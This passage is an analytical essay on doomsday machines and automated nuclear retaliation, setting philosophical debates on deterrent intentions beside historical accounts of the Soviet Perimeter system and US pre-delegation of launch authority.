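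Kahn saw a similar problem in American promises to protect Europe. Small provocations were almost bound to happen, and if the United States threatened general war over them, the threat would be too dangerous for the allies to live with if it was credible and would not protect them if it wasn't. He wanted forces able to fight limited wars instead. He objected to making destruction certain and leaving nobody in charge of it, not to terrible threats as such. Wohlstetter quotes him as suggesting that a small risk of utter destruction may deter a nation better than the certainty of lesser damage.

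### Intending to do something wrong

Even if engineers could ensure that the machine fired only after a real attack, its builders would still have arranged for retaliation that most people would consider monstrous and that would no longer prevent anything. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether it can be right to make such an arrangement.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, starts from what he calls a special deterrent situation, which has four features:

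- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack. Bluffing would probably not work, perhaps because spies would find out.
- The intention would very probably prevent the attack.
- The harm threatened and the harm prevented are both very large, and the threatened harm is about the same size or smaller.
- If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

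Kavka then assumes that when a great many lives are at stake, one should do what has the best expected results. To make this acceptable to people who think that some acts are always wrong, he limits the principle to cases in which the best option prevents serious injustice and carries at most a small risk of committing such an act. The defender should therefore form the intention to retaliate, because it will probably save millions of people and never need carrying out. Yet retaliating would be wrong, so it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do.

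This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which Kavka finds, at least implicitly, in philosophers as different as Aquinas, Kant and Bentham. The principle seems to cover conditional intentions as well. A man who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is hardly innocent merely because the insult never comes. Kavka replies that deterrent intentions are unusual. That man wants to kill if insulted, whereas the defender may have no wish to retaliate and adopts the intention only to prevent the occasion from arising. The intention also affects other people's behaviour whether or not anyone acts on it, and Kavka thinks a moral judgment must count those effects.

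The philosopher Anthony Kenny keeps the principle and concludes that nuclear deterrence is wrong if it requires an intention to kill innocent people. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, he examines people who renounce full-scale nuclear war but still defend keeping the weapons. Some of them think a few uses would be legitimate. Others think every use would be wrong but still want to deter, and Kavka's argument would help this second group.

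Kavka's argument does not support building Kahn's machine. The machine threatens many times more harm than the attack it is supposed to prevent, so it does not meet his third condition. The argument supports, at most, a threat of roughly equal destruction.

### Why a good leader might want a machine

Kavka adds that a rational and morally good leader could not intend to retaliate. Such a leader knows that there will be conclusive reasons not to, and nobody can rationally intend to act against reasons they regard as conclusive. To form the intention, the leader would have to become a worse person, for example through a re-education programme that made revenge seem more important than innocent lives. Kavka concludes, oddly, that it might be right for good people to corrupt themselves.

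Kavka mentions that the defender can avoid this by handing control of the punishment to a "retaliation-agent", which may be a vengeful person or a machine. With a machine, neither the leader nor the officers have to become vengeful. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) considers what to think of the crews who stand ready to retaliate. On Kavka's assumptions, they have done right by adopting the intention that protects their country, but they are also prepared to commit a massacre that would achieve nothing except vengeance. Lewis calls such a person a strange mixture of good and evil and leaves the judgment there. An automatic device would not need people like this, but it would also leave nobody able to refuse to retaliate.

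A doomsday machine does not free its builders from Kenny's objection. They may never think "I shall kill these people", but they deliberately arrange for the people to die if a certain event occurs. Kavka distinguishes a driver who speeds to hospital and accepts the risk of an accident from a mild young man who joins a violent gang and may later come to kill on purpose. Building a doomsday machine differs from both cases. The builders would not have to decide to kill later, as the gang member would, but they would have designed the machine to cause the deaths, whereas the driver does not set out to cause an accident.

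### Would it be rational to retaliate?

David Gauthier denied that intending to retaliate conflicts with retaliating. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he considered whether retaliation served the defender's own ends, not whether it was morally right. As MacIntosh explains the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), an agent may benefit from intending an action even if performing it would not be in the agent's interest. The intention is then rational, and for Gauthier a rational intention makes the intended action rational too.

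In the earlier game, the intention to retaliate is worth having because it prevents the attack. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating lowers the defender's payoff from −50 to −80, so under most theories of rational choice the defender should hold back. Gauthier would say the defender should retaliate, because retaliating is part of the policy that was rational to adopt.

Gauthier thought it inconsistent to accept a deterrent policy and reject the act it requires. David Lewis replied that the policy and the retaliation are separate actions, performed at different times, so one can be right while the other is wrong. If deterrence fails, he wrote, the right act of forming the intention to retaliate may cause the wrong act of retaliating.

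Lewis also considered a subtler defence of Gauthier. On this defence, a person who forms a real intention to retaliate must also form something like a desire to do so, and retaliating then satisfies that desire. Lewis answered that this makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire conflicts with everything else the person wants.

Gauthier later changed his theory. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) discusses two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. If one sincerely promises to return the other's help, both bring in their harvests more easily. Returning the help takes work and brings the farmer nothing further, but the farmer is still better off than if the two had never cooperated. Gauthier argued that this makes it rational to keep the assurance. According to a later comparison by MacIntosh, the 1994 theory covers assurances of this kind but no longer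 covers threats. A defender who retaliates after a failed threat, by contrast, ends up with −80, which is worse than the −50 it would have had if it had never made the threat.

If Gauthier had been right in 1984, a rational leader would not need a machine to overcome hesitation, although a decapitation strike could still prevent retaliation. But the enemy would have to believe that the leader accepted Gauthier's theory and would still accept it after losing several cities. Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's reasoning was sensible only if a prior commitment ensured that the threat would be carried out. A machine could provide that commitment whichever theory of rationality is correct, so the philosophical dispute matters more to whether one should build it than to whether it would work.

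### Can a warning justify the harm?

Lawrence Alexander's *The Doomsday Machine* (1980) defends automatic punishment on moral grounds. Alexander imagines a satellite that detects every crime and reads the criminal's state of mind. If the criminal knew that the act was a crime and had no excuse, the satellite destroys him with a ray, even if the crime was only deliberate overparking. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it once it has detected a crime. Alexander asks whether this punishment is excessive.

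Most people would say that it was. Alexander compares it with the case of a burglar with a weak heart who telephones a householder and demands that he leave his valuables in plain sight, because searching for them might kill him. The householder hides them anyway, and the burglar dies looking. In another case, a thief who cannot swim tells the owner of a castle to drain the moat. Few people think that the owner has to make the theft safe. Alexander then changes the details to test whether they matter. He lets the satellite miss two crimes out of three, or wait a year before firing, or has the harm come too late to stop the theft. He thinks none of these changes makes the satellite worse than the moat.

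Alexander concludes that people confuse retribution with prevention. Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve, so it must be proportionate to the offence. Prevention puts a danger in the way of an offence, as a moat does. For prevention, Alexander requires only that the person had no right to do the act and had adequate notice of the danger. A criminal who goes ahead has accepted a fair but very bad gamble. By this reasoning, a sheriff could set an automatic machine gun to fire on five hundred trespassers on the courthouse lawn, provided that he warned them five minutes in advance.

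Many readers will take the sheriff case as proof that the argument is wrong somewhere. Alan Goldman, whom Alexander quotes, objects that warning someone of unjust treatment doesn't make it just. If I warn you that I will assault you for saying something false, you can avoid the assault by keeping quiet, but I still have no right to assault you. The harm needs a justification apart from the warning. Alexander could reply that his first principle rules this case out, since you have a right to speak. But that reply doesn't cover the sheriff case, where the trespassers have no right to be on the lawn but surely keep some right not to be shot for being there.

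In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985), Warren Quinn imagined devices programmed to detect an offence and penalise the offender without any further human decision. He called these penalties mechanical punishments. He argued that people may protect themselves against wrongdoing, so they may set up such a device in advance to deter it. If that is permissible, and replacing the device with human officials changes nothing morally important, then the right to threaten punishment can justify punishing.

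Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, explains that Quinn did not think a state could punish someone solely to deter others, since that would use the person as a mere means. Otsuka disagrees, arguing that the right of self-protection can itself support such punishment. Quinn's approach is appealing when applied to retaliation after a nuclear attack. Under it, the justification would have to come from the threat, which was made while there was still something to protect, so it does not matter that retaliating would achieve nothing.

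But Quinn infers a right to carry out a threat from the right to make it, and Kavka and Lewis reject that step for nuclear deterrence. They can accept it for ordinary crimes, where the penalty falls on the person who ignored the threat, but nuclear retaliation usually falls on someone else.

### People who attacked nobody

Alexander's satellite destroys only guilty people who knew the risk. Alexander himself notes that a doomsday machine in the strict sense would destroy everyone. Kahn's machine would kill the attacking country's children, the defenders, and the populations of countries that had no part in the conflict. Hardly any of them would have had a choice about the attack, and those who had heard a warning could not have acted on it. Kahn's machine is therefore wrong under Alexander's two principles.

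The same objections apply to most ordinary nuclear retaliation. David Lewis observed that the bombs would fall mainly on people who obeyed the Soviet leadership out of fear, whom he regarded as its victims. According to Cogley (2017) in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, David Boonin has raised the related objection that self-defence theories of punishment would allow states to punish innocent people and to punish disproportionately. Cogley believes that a properly stated theory avoids both results, but such a theory could not be used to justify destroying cities.

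The attacker would certainly be to blame for these deaths, since he knew that attacking would bring them about. But the builders could be to blame too, because more than one person can be responsible for the same death. A kidnapper who knows that the police will shoot through his hostages shares the blame for their deaths, but the police still need to justify shooting.

Kavka's reply is stronger. He grants that retaliation would be wrong and defends only the commitment to it, which makes retaliation unlikely to happen. Innocent people on both sides may be safer if neither side dares to attack. Whether they are depends on the size of the risks, including the chance of a false trigger, and the defense fails if another deterrent would work nearly as well while endangering fewer people. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) sets out the criterion that force must be proportional to the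 good it is intended to achieve. Retaliation may achieve no good once deterrence has failed, in which case no amount of force would meet the criterion. A threat made before an attack could do a great deal of good by preventing it, but a much smaller threat than a doomsday machine might be enough.

Lewis thought that philosophers had made too much of the puzzle, and that it had nothing to do with the deterrence the United States practised. The puzzle disappears if retaliation would serve some purpose, such as destroying missiles the enemy has kept back, or if leaving the response uncertain would deter well enough. He noted that it also disappears if retaliation is automatic. Nobody then has to decide to do something wrong after the attack, and the only decision left to judge is whether to build the device.

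### Which faults could a better design avoid?

The government in *Dr. Strangelove* could end the secrecy around its doomsday machine by announcing it, without re-engineering the device. The threat to the whole world comes from the machine's weapons, not from its automation. A government could connect the same trigger to a few missiles aimed at military bases. Its own population would then no longer be a target, and far fewer innocent people would die, though many near the bases still would.

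A graded device could match its response to the size of the attack, so an enemy could no longer destroy four cities without retaliation. But the device would have to judge how large the attack was and who had made it, which gives it more ways to go wrong, and the enemy would have to recognise that a limited reply was limited. The strategist Krepon (2009) criticised Kahn's later work on escalation, which divided a possible war into forty-four steps, for presuming that the Soviets would respect the steps. He wrote that evidence that emerged after the Cold War showed this was badly mistaken.

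Leaders could keep a reversible device switched off in peacetime, or install a way to destroy its missiles in flight. This would reduce the number of years in which an accident could be fatal. It would also give an enemy something to bargain over after an attack.

A human veto has similar drawbacks, but they may be smaller than they appear. Suppose that a device without a veto retaliates against a real attack with probability 0.9 and fires by mistake with probability 0.02. A person with a veto stops nine in ten of the mistakes but also, out of fear or conscience, half of the justified launches. The chance of a mistake falls to 0.002 and the chance of real retaliation to 0.45, which is still far more than enough to deter the attacker in the earlier game, who stood to gain 10. An attack would now be worthwhile only for an attacker who stood to gain more than about 82. For most purposes, a tenfold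 reduction in mistakes would be worth some loss of certainty.

The figures apply only if the person with the veto is alive and has time to judge, and they don't resolve the moral difficulty Kavka identified. Alexander asks what the castle's owner should do if he comes home and finds crocodiles attacking a trespasser who had been warned about the moat, when he could call them off with a whistle. He leaves the question open, but says that if the owner is obliged to blow the whistle, people have a strong incentive to build machines that can't be called off. Anyone with a veto over nuclear retaliation is in the owner's position, and an attacker may reasonably hope that a decent person would use the veto.

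## What was the Soviet Perimeter system, and how automatic was it?

Perimeter is apparently still in Russian service and consists of sensors, a protected command post and rockets that broadcast launch orders as they fly. Its designers had to decide whether anyone should be able to withhold retaliation after an attack. People who worked on the system give conflicting accounts of what the designers decided.

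### Why the Soviet Union wanted it

Early Soviet missiles were poor weapons for retaliation. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chiefs of the General Staff, the Soviet high command, recalled that crews in the 1960s needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and attach its warhead. That was too slow to begin after bombs had fallen, so the strategy was to fire as early and as heavily as possible. By about 1970, a new missile with internal fuel tanks could be launched within a minute or two. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study by the contractor BDM for the Pentagon, includes his account among its interviews with former Soviet officials.

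Once the missiles were ready to fly, the order to fire became the weak point. At first, commanders sent launch orders down the ordinary chain of command by cable or radio. Podvig (2025) explains in *False alarms and incidents* that units checked the codes in an order against codes the General Staff had given them in advance, and that the weapons had no devices to block an unauthorised launch. Danilevich remembered that engineers worked first on preventing unauthorised launches and then on guaranteeing that authorised ones would happen. The Signal system, begun in 1967, let headquarters send the missile units any of thirty prepared orders. It was faster, but it could not help if the headquarters had been destroyed.

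The leaders were another source of doubt. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recounts a general's story of a 1972 exercise. Officers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industry. When they asked Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to push a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. After a severe stroke in 1976, Brezhnev took little part in governing.

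Almost everyone BDM interviewed thought the United States was preparing a first strike. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines and colleagues that he had firmly believed this from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Published accounts of a 1980 American directive suggested early attacks on the Soviet leadership and its command posts. From 1983, the United States based Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Vitalii Katayev, a strategic arms specialist on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, reasoned that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles and so could only be meant for the leaders in Moscow.

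These fears help explain why Perimeter mattered to Soviet officers in the 1980s, but not why the project began, because the Ministry of Defence had already ordered its development in 1974.

### Development and the test of November 1984

The Yuzhnoye design bureau made Perimeter's command rocket by replacing the warheads on an intercontinental missile, which NATO called the SS-17, with a radio unit weighing about 1.4 tonnes. The military test-launched seven of these rockets between 1979 and 1986. Six flights succeeded and one partly succeeded. The system entered service in January 1985, before the flight tests were over. The United States had deployed a command rocket in the 1960s, and Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had copied the idea.

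On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched forty minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) identified the launches as a rehearsal of Perimeter, relying on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system and on American officials who confirmed important details. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a message that activated a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. When the rocket came within radio range of Kazakhstan, it relayed the order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which left its silo and flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

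This was good evidence that an order could travel from the radio station to a missile thousands of kilometres away, but it did not test the sensors, because there was no nuclear explosion for them to detect. Blair identifies the command rocket as an SS-20, a shorter-range mobile missile, although the main programme used a converted SS-17. The engineers may have been testing a second type of rocket, or one of the accounts may have the type wrong.

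### What would happen in a war

Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff, gave the most detailed description of the sequence. He helped develop Perimeter and later wrote a book on nuclear command. Nicholas Thompson interviewed him for a 2009 *Wired* article, which IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* summarises. His description and the other accounts together give five steps.

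1. *Activation.* In peacetime the trigger is off. A senior official switches it on in a crisis. Korobushin, Katayev, Blair and Yarynich all agree about this. Blair alone adds that the activating message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, without which the radio station could not order a launch.
2. *Evidence of explosions.* Sensors look for signs that nuclear weapons have gone off on Soviet soil. Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and blast pressure, while Yarynich listed ground tremors, radiation and air pressure. The lists differ slightly from witness to witness, but every one of them describes a detonation trigger, not a warning trigger.
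3. *A check of the links.* If there have been explosions, the equipment tests whether the lines to the General Staff still work. Blair and Yarynich both describe this check. Only Yarynich mentions a waiting period. If the lines are working and no further sign of attack appears for some time, probably between fifteen minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, on the assumption that somebody is alive to give the order.
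4. *Transfer of authority.* If the lines are dead, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, whatever their rank. Yarynich says this, and so does the journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) tells the system's history. Hoffman puts three officers in a concrete bunker shaped like a globe.
5. *The broadcast.* The command rockets take off and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Every witness describes the rockets. Most of the detail is Blair's: a buried antenna sends the order to rocket sites up to 600 miles away, and the rockets pass over the missile fields during a flight of about thirty minutes. The missiles then launch without any action by their own crews.

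The conditions in the second and third steps must both hold, which protects against some obvious errors. A stray bomb might set off the sensors but would leave the telephone lines to Moscow working, and a broken cable might cut the lines but would not produce radiation. But if an attack killed the leaders and left the lines intact, Yarynich's version of the system would switch itself off.

It is unclear whether the machine or the officers would apply these tests. In Yarynich's version, the equipment checks the conditions and then hands authority to the officers. In a second-hand account on the blog Daily Kos (2009), three or four officers work through a checklist themselves: whether the switch is on, whether all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders has stopped, and whether there is seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. Officers who gather the evidence themselves are better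 placed to notice that something is wrong than officers who only receive the machine's result.

The leaders could also use the command rockets without the sensors. Rijmenants (2010), summarising Katayev's account, describes a central control that let them launch the rockets if they had detected an attack but had no time for the normal procedures. Perimeter was therefore also a fast way for leaders to send an order while they were still alive, not only a way to retaliate if they had been killed.

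### Who makes the last decision?

The witnesses agree that a person switches the system on, and they mostly agree that the command rockets launch the missiles automatically. They disagree about the steps in between.

| Witness | Connection with the system | What starts the command rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Responsible for the rocket forces' control systems | The sensors, with no need for anyone to push a button |
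| Katayev, 1993 | Central Committee specialist in strategic arms | The sensors, once leaders have removed a block |
| Surikov, 1993 | Led the design of the sensor trigger | Not the sensors, because the high command rejected that design |
| Danilevich, 1992 | Wrote strategy for the General Staff | Probably a person, because automatic triggering was too dangerous |
| Yarynich, 2009 | Helped to develop the system | Duty officers in a bunker |
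| Blair, 1993 | American researcher who interviewed designers and operators | Automatic equipment, with a small team for mechanical tasks |
| Hoffman, 2009 | Journalist and historian of the arms race | Three duty officers, after planners had second thoughts about full automation |
| Podvig | Researcher on Russian nuclear forces | A person, whose action is a final safeguard |

Only Korobushin and Katayev clearly describe a working trigger that needed no human decision after activation. Both were well placed to know, but they were not independent witnesses. Korobushin spoke to Hines on 10 December 1992 in Katayev's office, with Katayev taking part. The BDM team had tried to question people separately so that they would not influence each other, but admitted that this was not always possible. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), his doctoral thesis based on the same research, Hines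 also thanks Katayev for helping to arrange important interviews. Katayev also said that the system was definitely operational by the early 1980s, but it entered service only in 1985.

Viktor Surikov contradicted both men nine months later. He had been deputy director of a leading missile research institute, and he told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the system, including the sensors that were to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. His director and the Central Committee secretary in charge of military industry approved the design. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev turned it down, evidently after he became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, and the trigger "was never realized". According to Surikov, Korobushin was advising Akhromeyev and persuaded him to reject it.

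If so, Korobushin had advised against a device that he later told an American was finished and in place. He may have been describing the version with duty officers and thought their part too trivial to mention. He may also have wanted to impress his visitor. He brought up the Dead Hand when Hines asked about the American directive of 1980, to argue that attacks on the Soviet leadership would have been futile, and a fully automatic system best supported that argument. Surikov had less to gain from his account, in which his superiors refused to build what he had designed.

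Danilevich's account is harder to interpret. He first told Hines and colleagues that, once seismic readings had indicated a massive strike, a missile would take off and signal the remaining weapons to launch automatically. When the interviewer pointed out that somebody had to push a button in the American system, Danilevich answered "Yes, that's right", which could refer to either country. Asked about the subject again, he said that automatic retaliation was dangerous because it could cause an accidental nuclear war, and that the idea had been dropped. Yet soon afterwards he listed "automatic missiles" among the working means of sending a launch order. Part of the passage is marked as unclear in the transcript. His answers are consistent if a person had to launch the signalling missiles, which then transmitted the order automatically. Hines reports that other Soviet generals considered Danilevich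 perhaps the most credible authority on General Staff thinking, though he wrote strategy and did not build control systems.

Writers often cite Blair for the claim that Perimeter was fully automatic, because he called it a doomsday machine and described most of it as "totally automated". But his 1993 article already described a small team that had to be present to carry out certain procedures. He did not say whether the team was supposed to exercise judgement, but people whose action is necessary can refuse, whether or not the designers meant to give them a choice. By 2007 Blair was calling the system semi-automatic.

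These accounts are fairly consistent if engineers designed an automatic trigger, the high command refused to adopt it, and the military put the command rockets into service with a crew to launch them. Surikov and Danilevich support the first part of this sequence, and Yarynich, Hoffman and Podvig support the last. The dates also fit, since Akhromeyev took over the General Staff four months before Perimeter entered service.

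A semi-automatic system is therefore more likely, but the evidence is weaker than the number of sources suggests. Hoffman and Thompson both interviewed Yarynich, so their agreement with him adds little. Nearly all the evidence is recollection, which Burr and Savranskaya warn can distort with time, and a retired officer might prefer to remember that his side had rejected a reckless system. Burr and Savranskaya leave open whether the automatic trigger ever became fully operational.

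### What the duty officers change

On the four-step scale set out earlier, the semi-automatic version belongs with pre-delegation. The command rockets stay in their silos if the officers do nothing, so it is inaccurate to say, as writers often do, that the officers have a veto. Unusually, their authority takes effect only after a leader has switched the system on and a machine has detected signs of an attack.

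This may explain why even careful writers describe Perimeter differently. In a study of how an inadvertent nuclear war might begin, RAND calls it an automated system that permits a launch without oversight or real-time commands from the national leadership. That description fits both a system with no crew and one that leaves the decision to three officers whom no leader can reach.

The officers could refuse, but they would have little information to base that decision on. They would be underground with dead telephone lines and sensor readings, and would probably not know who had attacked, how many cities remained, or whether a surviving minister was trying to arrange a ceasefire.

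Judging by the first section's example, Akhromeyev would have given up very little deterrence by insisting on a crew. Retaliation had a 23 per cent chance in that example, partly because there was only a 50 per cent chance that anyone could give the order. If Perimeter raised this to 90 per cent, and the duty officers were no more willing to fire than the leaders were, the chance of retaliation would rise to about 40 per cent. Removing the officers would raise it to 81 per cent. An attacker who stood to gain 10 and lose 100 would hold back in all three cases.

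Neither version takes the decision away from a surviving leader while the lines to the General Staff still work.

### Was it meant to restrain Soviet leaders?

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely by protecting the Soviet Union from its own leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Thompson's article, where Yarynich and another Russian, Alexander Zheleznyakov, explain this. Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads". In their account, a leader who is told of incoming missiles can switch the system on and wait instead of launching on warning. The missiles will launch without him if the warning was true, and nothing happens if it was false.

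The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Let x be the probability that the warning is true, and r the chance that retaliation will follow a real attack even if the leader waits. Suppose that he thinks it exactly as bad to fire on a false alarm as to leave a real attack unanswered. Firing at once is a mistake with probability 1 − x, and waiting is a mistake with probability x(1 − r). He should fire only if

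x > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.2, he should fire when he is more than about 56 per cent sure that the attack is real, but if Perimeter raises r to 0.9, he should wait until he is about 91 per cent sure. Both figures are higher if he thinks firing on a false alarm is the worse mistake. Being able to wait mattered more in the Soviet Union than in the United States, because for a long time the Soviet military could not count on two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack.

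Perimeter does not protect the silos, so a leader who waits will lose many of the missiles in them. The Soviet Union depended heavily on land-based missiles, partly because its geography made submarines difficult to deploy. Surikov said that well-informed leaders did not trust their missiles and communications to survive an attack and respond effectively, and he thought this was why they preferred to strike first if war seemed certain. Danilevich was more confident. He thought that no attack could destroy all the silos, and that a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. A leader would need to share Danilevich's confidence to risk waiting.

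The control system that the rocket forces built alongside Perimeter also counts against the claim that Perimeter's purpose was restraint. Korobushin said his main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as sensors detected American missiles. A decision could travel from Moscow to every launch site in thirteen seconds, which he thought was fast enough to launch in time even if the leaders took ten minutes to decide. A country planning to absorb an attack before retaliating would not need such speed. In Katayev's account, leaders could fire the command rockets directly when time was short, which suggests that Perimeter itself could have been used to launch before American missiles landed.

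It is also doubtful that many Soviet leaders were hotheads who needed restraining. Alexei Kosygin, prime minister until 1980, strongly opposed launching on warning and forbade officials even to discuss it. Brezhnev had trembled during an exercise. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power two months after Perimeter entered service and led the Soviet Union until it dissolved. Danilevich said that Gorbachev never took part in the exercises at the command centre, so he was unlikely to stake everything on a system he had never practised using.

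Yarynich may still have been right about the effect. Perimeter might have made some leader more willing to wait, even if the people who ordered it wanted it for revenge. But there is no publicly known case of a leader who received a warning, switched Perimeter on and waited. The best-known Soviet false alarm, which Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged to be false in September 1983, happened more than a year before Perimeter entered service. The claim about purpose rests on the accounts of two men, given roughly 25 years after the system entered service.

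By switching the system on, the leader would trade the risk of a hasty decision for the risk of an error by the sensors or the crew. This would happen in a crisis, when Blair thought an accidental launch was most likely.

### Why keep it secret?

Soviet leaders never announced Perimeter, and it became widely known in the West only with Blair's article in October 1993, almost two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. The American officials who tracked the 1984 test evidently did not understand what they were seeing. While the Soviet Union existed, Perimeter could therefore have added little to the deterrent effect of ordinary Soviet retaliation, which American planners already feared.

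The Soviet government may have kept Perimeter secret because, as Schelling pointed out, revealing a capability can help an enemy defeat it. The Americans could have aimed warheads at the bunker and the buried antenna, jammed the signals or tried to deceive the sensors. That risk was a reason to hide the details, but the Soviet government could have revealed that the system existed without saying where it was.

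The best argument for Yarynich's interpretation, that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, is that the system was secret. Only those leaders needed to know about it for it to serve that purpose. The argument is not decisive, because the Soviet Union normally kept its nuclear forces secret and would have kept Perimeter secret whatever it was for.

Korobushin's interview suggests a plainer explanation. When Hines asked whether Soviet strategists used the concept of deterrence, Korobushin replied that the leadership might have, but that as a military man he had based all his calculations on launching a retaliatory strike while the enemy's missiles were still in flight. Officers who think this way build a system to work in a war and leave it to others to decide whether the enemy should know about it beforehand.

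Soviet officials responsible for deterrence relied on declarations. Danilevich said that everyone from the defence minister down had repeated that the Soviet Union would answer even a single American nuclear weapon with its full force. He called these statements propaganda and said that if the United States had really used one weapon, "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". So the Soviet government publicly claimed a commitment to automatic escalation that it did not have, and kept quiet about machinery that would have made one form of retaliation much harder to prevent. A strategist following Schelling would have publicized the machinery instead of relying on false declarations.

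### Is it still in service?

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise Perimeter and kept it on combat alert at all times. Korobushin had said a year earlier that it was not switched on. Both accounts can be right if crews man the system constantly but the trigger remains inactive until a crisis.

The most direct official confirmation came in 2011, when General Sergei Karakayev, commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was operational. He was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in making foreign governments believe it. His confirmation did not settle whether a person still makes the final decision to launch.

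In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the INF Treaty, which had banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Peck, in *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, took this as a sign that Perimeter might be coming back "deadlier than ever". But Karakayev had described the system as operational seven years earlier, so it had probably never gone away. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, worried instead that the American withdrawal might make Perimeter ineffective. Missiles based in Europe could reach Russia much sooner than missiles from America, and each silo they destroyed at the start would leave the command rockets with fewer weapons to launch.

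Russia has continued to spend money on nuclear command. In November 2020 President Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading the control systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", The Moscow Times (2020) reported, citing the Kremlin's account of the meeting. In its background on Perimeter, the newspaper said the system would launch missiles automatically, so people were still describing it as fully automatic long after Blair, Hoffman and Yarynich had described it as having a crew.

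In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, referred to the Dead Hand while quarrelling with Donald Trump on social media. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response. "Nuclear submarines" can mean ones that carry nuclear missiles or ones that only run on nuclear power. Medvedev had no authority over Russia's nuclear forces and revealed nothing about the system, so Trump was responding to a remark rather than a change in Russia's capabilities. One exchange is weak evidence about deterrence, but in this one a reminder of the Dead Hand prompted a military gesture and no visible restraint.

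## How have other nuclear states made retaliation certain?

No public evidence suggests that the United States, Britain or France ever built anything like Perimeter, although all three had to plan for an attack that killed their leaders. They hid missiles at sea, gave officers authority in advance, and made sure that a leader's order could still reach their forces late, even after the leader had died. North Korea has fewer of these options, and in 2022 it promised by law to retaliate "automatically".

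### Weapons that can wait

A submarine with nuclear missiles can stay hidden for months, so a country that has one at sea does not need to fire before the first warheads land. Britain has had at least one on patrol at all times since 1969. The country's usual leader still makes the decision but has longer to make it. A handbook from the US Department of Defense expects the president to hear about the diplomatic and legal implications of a nuclear strike, and perhaps to consult allies. The seven minutes in Blair's schedule would hardly be enough for that, but a president who survived the attack could do it afterwards and still have submarines to retaliate with.

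Submarines keep s high in the earlier arithmetic even if the order comes late, but they do less to raise c, the chance that somebody with authority can reach the forces. Seawater blocks most radio signals, and a captain who replies to a message may reveal his position. Navies have therefore let submarine crews launch with little help from shore. The United States put code locks on its submarine missiles only in the 1990s, and British crews still don't need a code from shore to launch. Several people on board have to act together, but their discipline is the main protection against an unauthorised launch. Britain's fleet is small, and with one submarine on patrol, an enemy that tracked it could eliminate the whole deterrent.

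The United States also kept some of its bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the runway. From 1961 about a dozen flew at any time with nuclear bombs on board. One collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain in 1966, and another crashed near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered plutonium, and the Air Force stopped the flights after the second.

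### Officers with authority to fire

Under American law only the president has the basic authority to order nuclear use, but the president may delegate it to subordinate officers, according to the congressional study *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*. In 1957 Dwight Eisenhower approved delegating it in advance, and senior commanders received detailed instructions in 1959. They could use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to get a decision from the president or a successor.

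This made retaliation possible even if Washington was lost, but it also meant that a broken telephone line could leave the decision to a general. In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President John F. Kennedy that a commander who faced a large Soviet military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the arrangement in place, as did Lyndon Johnson at first.

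Standing instructions code-named Furtherance came closer to automation. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. The instructions allowed this even if only one of the two had attacked, and even if the attack was accidental or used no nuclear weapons. In October 1968 President Johnson approved changes that let commanders limit the response and ruled out a nuclear response to a conventional attack. A rigid order to people can have several of the same faults as a doomsday machine. The United States keeps secret whether any of its officers holds such authority today.

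Pre-delegation could have deterred an attack on Washington only if the Soviet government knew or suspected that it existed. The United States kept the main documents classified for decades. But Soviet planners could hardly rule out that American generals would act alone, so the secrecy probably weakened deterrence less than it did for the film's doomsday machine.

### Aircraft and rockets that carry an order

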